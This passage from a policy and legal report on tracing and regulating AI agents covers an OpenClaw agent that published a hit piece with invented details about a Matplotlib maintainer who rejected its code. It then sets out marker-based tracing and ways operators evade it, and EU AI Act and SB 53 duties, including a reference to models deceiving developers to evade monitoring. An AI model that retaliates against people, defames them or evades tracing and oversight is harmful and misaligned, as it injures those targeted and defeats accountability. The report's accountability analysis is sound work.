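The school could at least open its own agents' trace, but a person harmed by a stranger's agent sees only what the agent did and may not know whom to ask for a trace. Scott Shambaugh was in that position in February 2026. He helps maintain Matplotlib as a volunteer. It is a charting library for the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. An account called crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to Matplotlib's code on GitHub. According to its website, the account was an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer with little supervision.

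Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a person who understands each change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, based partly on invented details.

### What Shambaugh could find out

Shambaugh could read everything the agent did in public, including its blog and an apology it later posted. He also downloaded its GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack about eight hours into that stretch. A person would have had to sleep, so this is fairly good evidence that software was doing the work.

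He could not find out which model the agent used, what its instructions were or whose computer it ran on. Nobody has to prove their identity to set up OpenClaw. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that nobody could even rule out, from public information, that the agent was a person pretending to be an AI.

Shambaugh asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February without giving a name. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the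 agent was doing. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that whoever wrote it could post there. Shambaugh could not verify the rest. He had found some clues about the operator's location and background, but he did not share them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

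Shambaugh's main remedy was to respond in writing, and he drafted a reply on the day of the attack. About a quarter of the comments he saw online still sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. He calls the attack "well-crafted and emotionally compelling". It stayed online after the agent apologised. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. The account soon became inactive.

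There may have been a legal way to identify the operator. GitHub's corporate terms allow accounts that only perform automated tasks, but a person has to register each one, give a valid email address and take responsibility for its actions. American courts can let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and demand such details from a platform. That takes time and money, and may turn up only a throwaway email address. Shambaugh does not mention a lawsuit.

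He contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, a news site whose coverage of the story included quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publication had a reputation to protect.

### Planting a marker for the model's vendor to find

Shambaugh could see what the agent did but not who ran it. If the agent used a rented model, the company hosting that model (the vendor) had the opposite problem, because it knew the customer's account but had no reason to connect it with Matplotlib. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its logs for the marker. In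 Shambaugh's case it might have worked like this:

1. GitHub's abuse team replies to the agent's code request and includes an invented reference, such as "case QX-4417-LM". The operator had told the agent to check for mentions, so it will probably read the reply.
2. The team notes when the agent responds. It sends the marker and a window of a few minutes to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the text that its models received in that window. The search takes place inside the vendor, so GitHub sees nothing from other customers' sessions.
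4. A vendor that finds the marker has the session and the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or give the details to the authorities under the appropriate legal procedure.

Switching between vendors would not necessarily have let the operator prevent this, because whichever vendor handled the reply would have the marker in its logs. An ordinary passage can also serve as the marker if it is long enough and only one session received it in that window, so a vendor that still had its logs could perhaps have searched for Shambaugh's original refusal.

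An exact code is easy to lose, because speech recognition may mishear it or a summary may omit it. A malicious operator can also have another program rewrite everything before it reaches the vendor. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of ordinary traits, such as the mood of a caller or the layout of a web page. The investigator draws k traits at random from a list of n and works them into what the agent reads. The vendor uses a classifier to look for those traits and reports any session that contains at least m of them. With n = 30 and k = 5 there are 142,506 combinations, so a combination can be distinctive even if each trait is common.

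Chocron and colleagues tested this in three settings. For agents that talk to people, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations. For agents that collect web pages, they marked 10,000 real pages and used about 200,000 others for comparison. For hacking agents, they had a small model attempt fifteen practice challenges. The results below are for five planted traits. The vendor had to find three of them in conversations and four in the other settings.

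| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after rewriting aimed at the traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Exact codes worked better when nobody tried to remove them. The search found every code planted in a conversation or a hacking challenge, and the best-placed codes on web pages usually remained even when an AI model extracted the page's content first.

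As with monitoring alerts, a low error rate can still mean that most matches are false. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would give about 150 false matches as well as the correct one. A stricter search that required six matches out of nine traits would cut that to about 20 but find only 79 per cent of marked conversations. Planting a second, different set of traits later could leave only two or three false matches, if the errors were independent and the same customers were active both times. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for somebody to review.

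The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material. The error rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions, and no vendor ran the search on its real logs.

### When the search fails

To avoid a match in the conversation test, an operator has to hide at least k − m + 1 = 3 of the five planted traits without knowing which five they are. To be certain of this, they would have to remove 28 of the 30 possible traits. Rewriting every recognisable trait still defeated most searches, and only 19.2 per cent succeeded. With nine planted traits, 84.7 per cent of the vendor's searches succeeded after such rewriting, and the rewritten messages had doubled in length and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. That damage would hamper a scammer who needs a fluent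 conversation, but it would be less of a deterrent to somebody who needs only one attack to succeed.

An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware avoids the search, because no vendor receives the text. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that even criminals want the stronger models that vendors host. They cite attackers who used Claude Code for espionage. However, OpenClaw agents run on a mix of commercial and open models, so the excluded case could include many of them.

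A planted marker also has to reach an agent that is still active. If investigators can't contact the agent directly, they have to guess which pages it will visit or which people it will contact next. The vendor must be honest and willing to take part, and it must still have the log. Some cloud providers keep no lasting logs for certain business customers. The account may belong to an intermediary. For example, a search at OpenAI for an agent built with HubSpot's Breeze might lead only to HubSpot, which would then have to search its own records.

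Finally, a match shows only that an account's model received the text. Anyone who pasted GitHub's reply into a chatbot to ask about it would also match. Somebody could also feed the marker to another person's agent to frame that person.

### Identifiers and signed delegation

A marker is for agents whose operators have not identified themselves. An agent can instead carry an identifier from the start, which is one of the visibility measures that Chan and colleagues proposed. The simplest identifier is a line of text in each request. Since July 2026 the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has recommended that the connecting software identify itself on every request (Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026)). Such a line may identify the program but need not include the operator's name, and an operator can enter a false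 one.

A digital signature makes the identifier harder to fake. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving service checks the signature with a matching public key. Nobody can produce that signature without the secret key. Somebody also has to maintain a register that connects the key with a person. AI Frontiers argues for IDs tied to registered records, and Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would model registration on company law, with limited liability as an incentive to sign up. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a single agent may consist of several copies running on different models, so it isn't obvious what one entry should cover. MJ Rathbun used several models in turn, so an entry for the model would have been little help compared with one for the operator.

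Identification can also put an agent at a disadvantage. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, and Shambaugh refused its code partly for that reason. An operator who wanted the next contribution accepted would have a motive not to disclose that it came from an agent.

Signed delegation adds proof that a person gave an agent permission to act. South and colleagues proposed a version of it in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Anna wants an agent to buy her a train ticket for under €100 by Friday. An identity provider issues a digital token confirming who Anna is, and a second token describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, links Anna to the agent and states the spending limit and the deadline. The railway checks the signatures and the limits before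 it sells the ticket. Anna can revoke the permission, but a railway that doesn't check for revocations might accept the token until it expires.

| | Planted marker | Declared identifier | Signed delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The vendor and an authorised investigator, but not the operator | The operator and the services that check | The user, the operator, an identity provider and the services that check |
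| What it reveals | An account, after a search | Whatever the identifier contains, on each request | Who gave the agent which powers, to each service that checks |
| How to forge it | Feed a copied marker to another agent | Copy an unsigned name, or steal a key | Steal a key, or trick the user into approving |
| How to strip it | Rewrite the agent's inputs, or run a model privately | Leave it out | Leave it out wherever services don't insist on it |

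Delegation suits purchases and other transactions because the seller can refuse an agent that has no token. It would have done little to help Priya, whose seat Daniel's agent cancelled, because a valid token from Daniel would have shown his permission, not hers. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for revocable delegation and for verifying agents' identities and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

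### One action in several companies' logs

Even when everyone involved can be identified, the record of one action may be split among several companies. Suppose a florist's agent orders a delivery through a courier's MCP server, and the courier's system asks a payments company to charge the florist's customer, who is charged twice. The model's vendor has the text that led to the order, the florist has the agent's trace, the courier has the request it received, and the payments company has two charges. To find out who caused the second charge, an investigator would have to match four logs by time and amount.

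Engineers solve this inside a single company with a trace ID, a long random number that the first system creates and every later system copies into its log. MCP's specification had no agreed way to pass this number along, although some tools already did so. The release of 28 July 2026 set standard names for the fields that carry it. Without them, one company might look for the number under a different name from the one another company used, which would break the link. A trace that starts in the agent's software can now follow a call through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

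This closes only part of the gap. The convention applies when companies choose to pass the number on, and it doesn't require them to keep a log or show it to an outsider. The number identifies a task, not a person, and a company can drop or replace it. In the same release, the maintainers began to phase out MCP's own logging feature and recommended alternatives including OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Before the release, *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance*, by AuthZed, a company that sells access-control software, criticized MCP for creating no lasting record of which person triggered a tool call, and none of the July changes adds such a record.

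The July release is the latest. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, lists agent identity among the priorities for future versions. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), published in November, announces a plan for two releases a year. Choices about future versions will affect a lot of software, because developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

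A technical standard can make logs easier to combine, but only a contract or a law can make companies keep and disclose them. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require traceability now, because current thinking about liability assumes one agent with one developer, one deployer and one user. In the florist's case, two companies may each have a record showing that their own part worked.

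### Anonymous use

Shambaugh called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners, yet he offered this owner anonymity. Those positions are compatible because he needed to know what had gone wrong more urgently than who the owner was. People also have good reasons to use agents anonymously. Someone might ask an agent to read about a disease or about legal protections for whistleblowers. A permanent identifier on every request would let websites link these requests to each other, and a central register of owners would attract thieves and governments.

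Planted markers intrude little on most people, since nobody has to register and the vendor searches only on request. But the method identifies anyone whose agent read the marked text, whether or not they did anything wrong. A government could put a marker on a banned news site and ask vendors to identify the people whose agents had visited it. Under the proposal, the vendor keeps each request secret from the operator, so the person being traced cannot object at the time. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties, log them for audit and have somebody review a match before anyone acts on it. It would also be sensible to require a court's approval before the vendor reveals a name, and to notify the account holder afterwards.

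The amount of identification required should also depend on what the agent does. A seller has good reason to ask who runs an agent that signs a contract. For an agent that reads public pages or comments on code, a lasting pseudonym is usually enough, as long as a court can order the platform to reveal the account holder after serious harm. Stricter rules would mainly burden ordinary customers, since a determined attacker can run a model privately.

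### From an account to a responsible person

A successful search leads to an account, which may be in a false name or belong to an employer. A thief may have used the account holder's key, or hidden instructions on a web page may have redirected a harmless agent that the holder deployed. Chocron and colleagues distinguish harm the operator intended from harm the operator did not intend, but they leave open whether the operator is responsible for unintended harm.

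Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that MJ Rathbun wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an agent. The speed and style of the posts pointed to an agent. But the operator was anonymous, gave an apology that Shambaugh considered half-hearted, and could have invented the whole account. The estimates are one person's judgement, made without a record of what the operator had typed.

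Vendors' logs might have contained that record. They would normally include the operator's messages to the agent and the agent's personality file. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. Successive copies in the logs could show when the file changed, and perhaps who changed it. Since the operator used several vendors, each would have only part of the history. A vendor that finds a marker should preserve the session as well as the name, because the name alone does not show whether the operator ordered the agent's actions or neglected to supervise it.

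Neglect may be enough for liability. The operator says they gave the agent public accounts, answered its questions about comments with "you respond, dont ask me" and kept it running after the attack. In an American defamation case, a private person generally has to prove that the publisher was at least negligent, and a court could find negligence in these facts. GitHub's terms make the account holder responsible to GitHub, but that alone does not give Shambaugh a claim. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to identify a defendant and prove the other parts of the case.

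## The EU AI Act's rules on logs, monitoring and incident reports

A person who sues over an agent's conduct usually needs records that somebody else holds, and liability rules do not guarantee that those records exist. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require some companies to keep such records, monitor their agents in use and report serious failures. It covers AI sold or used in the European Union, wherever the company is based.

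Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or that the company selling them intends for a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes recruitment and uses in education, credit scoring and policing, but not customer refunds or ordinary coding. The rules would therefore not normally cover the shop's refund agent or the agent that deleted Lemkin's data.

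### A hiring round in 2028

In this invented case, a supermarket chain buys an agent in January 2028 to screen applications for store manager jobs. A small software company makes the agent and runs it on a model rented from a large AI developer. In the Act's terms, the software company is the agent's provider and the chain is its deployer.

The chain tells the agent to favour "steady recent experience". The agent reads each CV, looks up previous employers on the web, scores the applicant out of 100 and emails a rejection to everyone below 50. It takes the instruction as a reason to penalise any gap of more than a year. Of the 2,000 applicants, 150 have taken at least a year of parental leave, and 130 of those are women. The agent rejects 135 of the 150 (90 per cent), compared with 47 per cent of everyone else. One of the rejected applicants is Lucia, who has run a shop for eleven years.

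This is probably indirect sex discrimination, which EU law forbids. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Having taken a year of leave is weak evidence of whether somebody can manage a store.

| Duty | Model developer | Software company | Supermarket chain | Regulator | Lucia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Gives the software company the information and access they have agreed in writing | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls (Article 26) | Can demand the logs | Cannot demand the logs |
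| Human oversight (Article 14) | As for logs | Designs the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Appoints trained staff with authority to intervene (Article 26) | Can check both | Nothing |
| Use (Article 26) | Nothing | Receives word of problems | Monitors the agent, suspends it if it poses a risk and tells applicants about it | Receives word of risks and serious incidents | Learns that a high-risk system is involved |
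| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | As for logs | Collects and analyses data on performance | Passes on relevant information | Can demand the monitoring plan | Nothing |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Has a separate duty if its model poses systemic risk | Reports, investigates and corrects | Tells the software company, then the regulator | Must act within seven days | Nothing, though she can complain |
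| Explanation (Article 86) | Nothing | Nothing directly | Explains the agent's role and the main elements of the decision | Can look into a complaint | The explanation, if she asks |

### When the rules apply

The case is set in 2028 because these rules have almost no effect on hiring agents yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start.

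| Provisions | What they cover | Date for a hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems only | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 72, 73 and 86 | High-risk systems only | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |

(High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.)

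The middle row needs explaining. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and postpones only the part that defines high-risk systems and sets out the main duties. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside that part, so they formally apply already. But they depend on the postponed definition, and Article 111 exempts systems that are on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant rejected by an agent today therefore almost certainly has no right to an explanation under Article 86. She would have to rely on equality law, or on data protection law, which already restricts some fully automated decisions.

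The exemption could last for years. If the software company had sold its agent to one customer in November 2027, it could go on selling identical copies without taking on the new duties, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. How long an agent stays exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant change of design. Replacing the underlying model can alter every score, even if the rest of the product stays the same. This should count as significant because the model does the assessing, but the regulation leaves the point unclear. A provider that wants to remain exempt has a reason to argue that it doesn't count, or to keep using an outdated model. Lucia benefits from the new rules only because her agent first went on sale in 2028.

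### What the log has to contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The Act lists specific items to log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for hiring. Those items include the database searched and the people who verified the result.

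The software company therefore has a lot of freedom over what to log. A minimal log might hold an application number, a score and a time, which would show that the agent rejected Lucia but not why. A fuller log would also hold her CV, the chain's instruction, the version of the model, the web pages the agent opened and any change a recruiter made to the result. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Record keeping*, suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes by users. With the fuller log, an investigator could run Lucia's application again without the gap and see whether the score rose.

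Companies usually look to technical standards for this sort of detail, and a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards on high-risk systems are expected in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The relevant standards include a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) and an international one on logging for AI systems (ISO/IEC 24970), both of which were still drafts in 2025. Until a harmonised standard is in place, the software company has to decide for itself what an adequate log contains.

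The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for hiring, since French law, for example, gives people five years from discovering discrimination to claim damages. The words "suited to the system's purpose" give a regulator some basis for expecting a longer period. But CVs are sensitive, so the chain, like Maya's clinic, might keep only a short record of each decision for the longer period.

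The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. The model's full reasoning may exist only on the model developer's servers, and Articles 12 and 19 do not require the developer to keep it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, lists as one obstacle to overseeing agents that another company may control the logs a supervisor needs. Article 25 partly addresses this by obliging the software company and the model developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A well-drafted contract would cover how long the developer keeps logs, but the Act does not require it to.

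### The employer's duty to supervise

Under Article 14, the agent must be designed so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override a result and stop it safely. The software company can build these measures into the agent or tell the chain which ones to take. For example, it might provide a screen that shows the reasons for each score, and state in the instructions that a recruiter must read every rejection before the agent sends it.

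It is debatable how far the chain has to follow those instructions. The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and refers to their "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The chain would probably be in breach if it let the agent send rejections that nobody had read. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers have to design for oversight but deployers do not have to put the measures into practice. That seems too strong, though it is more plausible for elaborate measures, such as a specialist team that follows the agent live, because the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend that far.

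A recruiter who reads every rejection could still miss the problem, because the pattern shows up only when somebody compares groups of applicants. Each rejection looks reasonable on its own, with a gap in the CV and a score of 41. Reading 1,000 of them at two minutes each would also take 33 hours, and the tests on Claude Code users suggest that attention falls well before then.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The chain could, for instance, pause the agent whenever its rejection rate for one group was more than 20 percentage points above the rate for everyone else; here the difference was 43 points. Article 26 does not explicitly require this comparison. The 2026 amendments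 allow deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to check for bias, but state that this creates no obligation to do so.

The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Without that notice, Lucia would have no reason to ask about an agent. Before using such a system on existing employees, an employer must notify them and their representatives. The Act also lets member states give workers stronger protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

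### General agents and the Commission's guidance

Many employers will not buy a specialised hiring product. The chain might already pay for a general office agent, and a manager could give it a folder of CVs and ask for the best fifty.

Gardhouse and colleagues quote the European Commission's answer to a common question about agents, which says that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and usually counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. They also describe the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification, under which a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material presents such uses as feasible.

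If the office agent's maker has properly ruled out hiring as a use and the manager uses it for hiring anyway, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It takes on the duties that the software company had, including logging and incident reports. The original maker would normally have to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But it owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The chain would then be legally responsible for an agent that it cannot inspect. Managers who know this rule have a good reason not to use a general agent for hiring, but the rule won't deter those who don't know it.

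The Commission has still said little about the problems particular to agents. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" once, as a category for organisations that apply to assess AI systems, and adds no rules for agents.

### Monitoring after sale

Once a high-risk agent is in use, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the agent interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

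The software company is in some ways better placed than the chain to notice discrimination. If forty employers use the agent, the company may see a high rejection rate across all of them for applicants who have taken parental leave, while a single employer might attribute its own rate to chance. But the software company needs its customers' results to see this, and the chain may not want to share data on its applicants. Article 26 obliges the chain to pass on information "where relevant", a vague phrase that could cause disputes.

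The provider must set out its methods in a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template, but the EU dropped that requirement to give companies more flexibility. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template, three months before the duties begin for new hiring agents.

### Reporting the incident

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters in Lucia's case because A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example, and discriminatory hiring is very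 similar.

The table applies the deadlines in the European Commission's online text of *Article 73* to a case in which an analyst at the chain notices the pattern on 6 March 2028 and recognises it as discrimination.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The chain informs the software company immediately, then the national regulator, and suspends the agent if it may pose a risk |
| 7 March | If the software company has not replied, the chain takes over the duty to report |
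| 21 March at the latest | The software company reports to the regulator, or does so earlier if it finds that the agent probably caused the incident |
| Within seven days of the report | The regulator takes appropriate measures |
| No fixed date | The software company investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault |

The 24-hour limit for a reply comes from the Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission published that draft in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August, and does not appear to have issued a final version.

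Some incidents have shorter deadlines. A provider has ten days to report a death, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. The two-day limit could apply to Lucia's case if employers in several countries use the same agent.

Article 73 also requires the software company to inform the authorities before changing the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This rule is valuable for agents because investigators may need to rerun the original version, which METR could not do with OpenAI's model after the Hugging Face break-in. But the rule applies to the agent's provider, so it would not necessarily stop the model developer from retiring the model that the provider rents.

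Reporting depends on somebody noticing the problem and admitting what it is. The 15 days start when a company becomes aware of a serious incident, and a company could spend weeks debating whether a 90 per cent rejection rate is unlawful. Another difficulty, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that harm from an agent may result from its model, tools and settings together. Here the chain's instruction, the software company's design and the model's interpretation all contributed. The Act reduces this difficulty by requiring a report once a causal link to the system is reasonably likely, even if nobody yet knows which part was at fault.

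When the regulator receives a report about fundamental rights, it must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as a national equality body, but nobody has to tell Lucia. Under the amended Article 77, the equality body can then obtain documents through the regulator.

### What Lucia can obtain

Article 86 gives her the right to get from the chain a clear and meaningful explanation of the agent's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If other EU law already provides the same right, that law applies instead.

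How much this right helps her depends on how specific the answer is. The chain might write, "We used AI to help assess your suitability for the role", which would not explain why it rejected her. A useful answer would be that an AI agent gave her 41 points out of 100, that the chain rejected everyone below 50 without further review, and that a gap in her employment lowered her score. The chain can give that answer only if its log contains the reasons, and Article 12 does not clearly require the log to include them.

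Even the better answer covers only her own application, and to show indirect discrimination she needs to know how other applicants fared. In *Meister*, a 2012 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, so the chain has its own reason to keep good logs.

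Lucia can also complain to the regulator under Article 85. The regulator can obtain logs that she cannot, but it does not have to award her compensation or reopen her application. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so she would have to bring her claim under equality law. The explanation she can get under Article 86 is only a first step towards contesting the decision.

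### Duties on general-purpose models

The company that developed the rented model has separate duties, even if nobody uses it for hiring. These duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as components in many products. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act. If the software company can't get this information, it can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

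Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

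A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of them, so the developer may never have tested how its model treats career breaks.

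The duties on these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may show how readily it will use these powers.

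The AI Office also supervises many agents built by the developer of the underlying model. If the large AI developer had sold the hiring agent itself, it would have reported the incident to the AI Office. The Office would then have passed the information to the regulator in the country where the developer or its representative is based, which might not be Lucia's country. National authorities would still have supervised the chain.

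The AI Office can investigate the agents it supervises by entering business premises in the EU, copying records, questioning staff, ordering a company to explain its system and requiring it to preserve data. It can fine a company for breaching any provision that applies to that company. An AI Office investigation would fully meet Bovens's definition of accountability. The list of fines that national regulators use does not name Articles 72, 73 or 86, so penalties for breaching those articles will depend more on national law.

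### How much regulators can see

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was designed for products whose risks stay much the same after sale. Regulators receive most of their information before a system or model goes on the market. That information may be accurate at the time, but an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and tasks it gets later. Companies have to update their risk assessments, but they can generally do so through periodic reports, which may not show what the agent is doing now. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to have "ongoing visibility into how these systems behave in practice".

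Articles 72 and 73 weaken part of this argument. The Act requires continuous monitoring for as long as the agent is in use, and reports of serious incidents. Deployers must also contact the regulator, so it does not rely entirely on the company that sold the agent. Regulators can also inspect premises unannounced and demand logs.

But the software company does the continuous monitoring internally. In the hiring case, the regulator would have had a registration entry and could have asked for the monitoring plan. It would not have received the rejection rates in January or February, and would have had no particular reason to ask for them. It would first have learned about the agent's conduct from the report in March. If nobody at the chain had compared the groups, there might have been no report. The criticism is largely right about what regulators see, although it understates what companies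 must do.

Limited staffing makes this worse. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, many of whom do not work on enforcement, and that a German draft law provided for 100 posts at the national regulator. Offices of this size could not read live traces from thousands of employers. Having the state collect every applicant's CV would also be a serious intrusion.

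A more practical option would be for the software company to file a short quarterly report on agents that make decisions about people. The report could give the number of decisions, the differences between groups, how often people overrode the agent, and any change of model. A regulator could check these figures with a small staff and ask for individual logs only where something looked wrong. The report would probably have exposed the parental-leave problem, if the company had chosen to compare that group.

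### The case for lighter duties

The European Union said it postponed the rules because the standards were late, many national authorities were not ready, and complying had become a heavier burden than lawmakers expected. The software company in the example could spend a large sum on a logging system in 2026 and then find that the final standard required a different one. Large companies can absorb this cost more easily, so strict rules with unclear requirements may strengthen the biggest suppliers.

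The amendments also make some duties permanently lighter. More small and medium-sized companies can use simplified documentation and quality procedures, and somewhat larger companies now face lower maximum fines. The EU argues that replacing the compulsory monitoring template will let companies design monitoring that suits their organisation. That is reasonable, because a hiring agent and an agent that helps run a power station need very different checks.

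Heavy duties could also push employers back to screening by hand. Human recruiters discriminate too, and they rarely leave a log from which anyone could rerun their decisions. An agent with good records could make unfair treatment easier to prove.

These arguments justify simpler requirements and clearer guidance better than they justify postponing everything. An employer does not need a technical standard to keep the logs it already has, name a person who can stop the agent, or tell applicants that they are dealing with an agent. The EU could have introduced those duties in August 2026 and left the detailed design requirements until later. Applicants now have to wait until at least December 2027 for protections that would cost most employers little.

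### Incident reporting in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required a different kind of incident report since January 2026. It applies to companies that develop models using extremely large amounts of computation. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

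Lucia's rejection would not qualify, because SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries. But it also covers one kind of event that Article 73 would miss. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, where a hiring law would not apply.

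Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing duties on the type of developer, as SB 53 does, because regulators do not have to predict how people will use an agent. The drawback is that smaller companies can build and run capable agents without falling under the law. In the hiring case, SB 53 could apply to the model developer, but the software company and the supermarket chain would not have to report anything.

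## Singapore's framework for assigning responsibility

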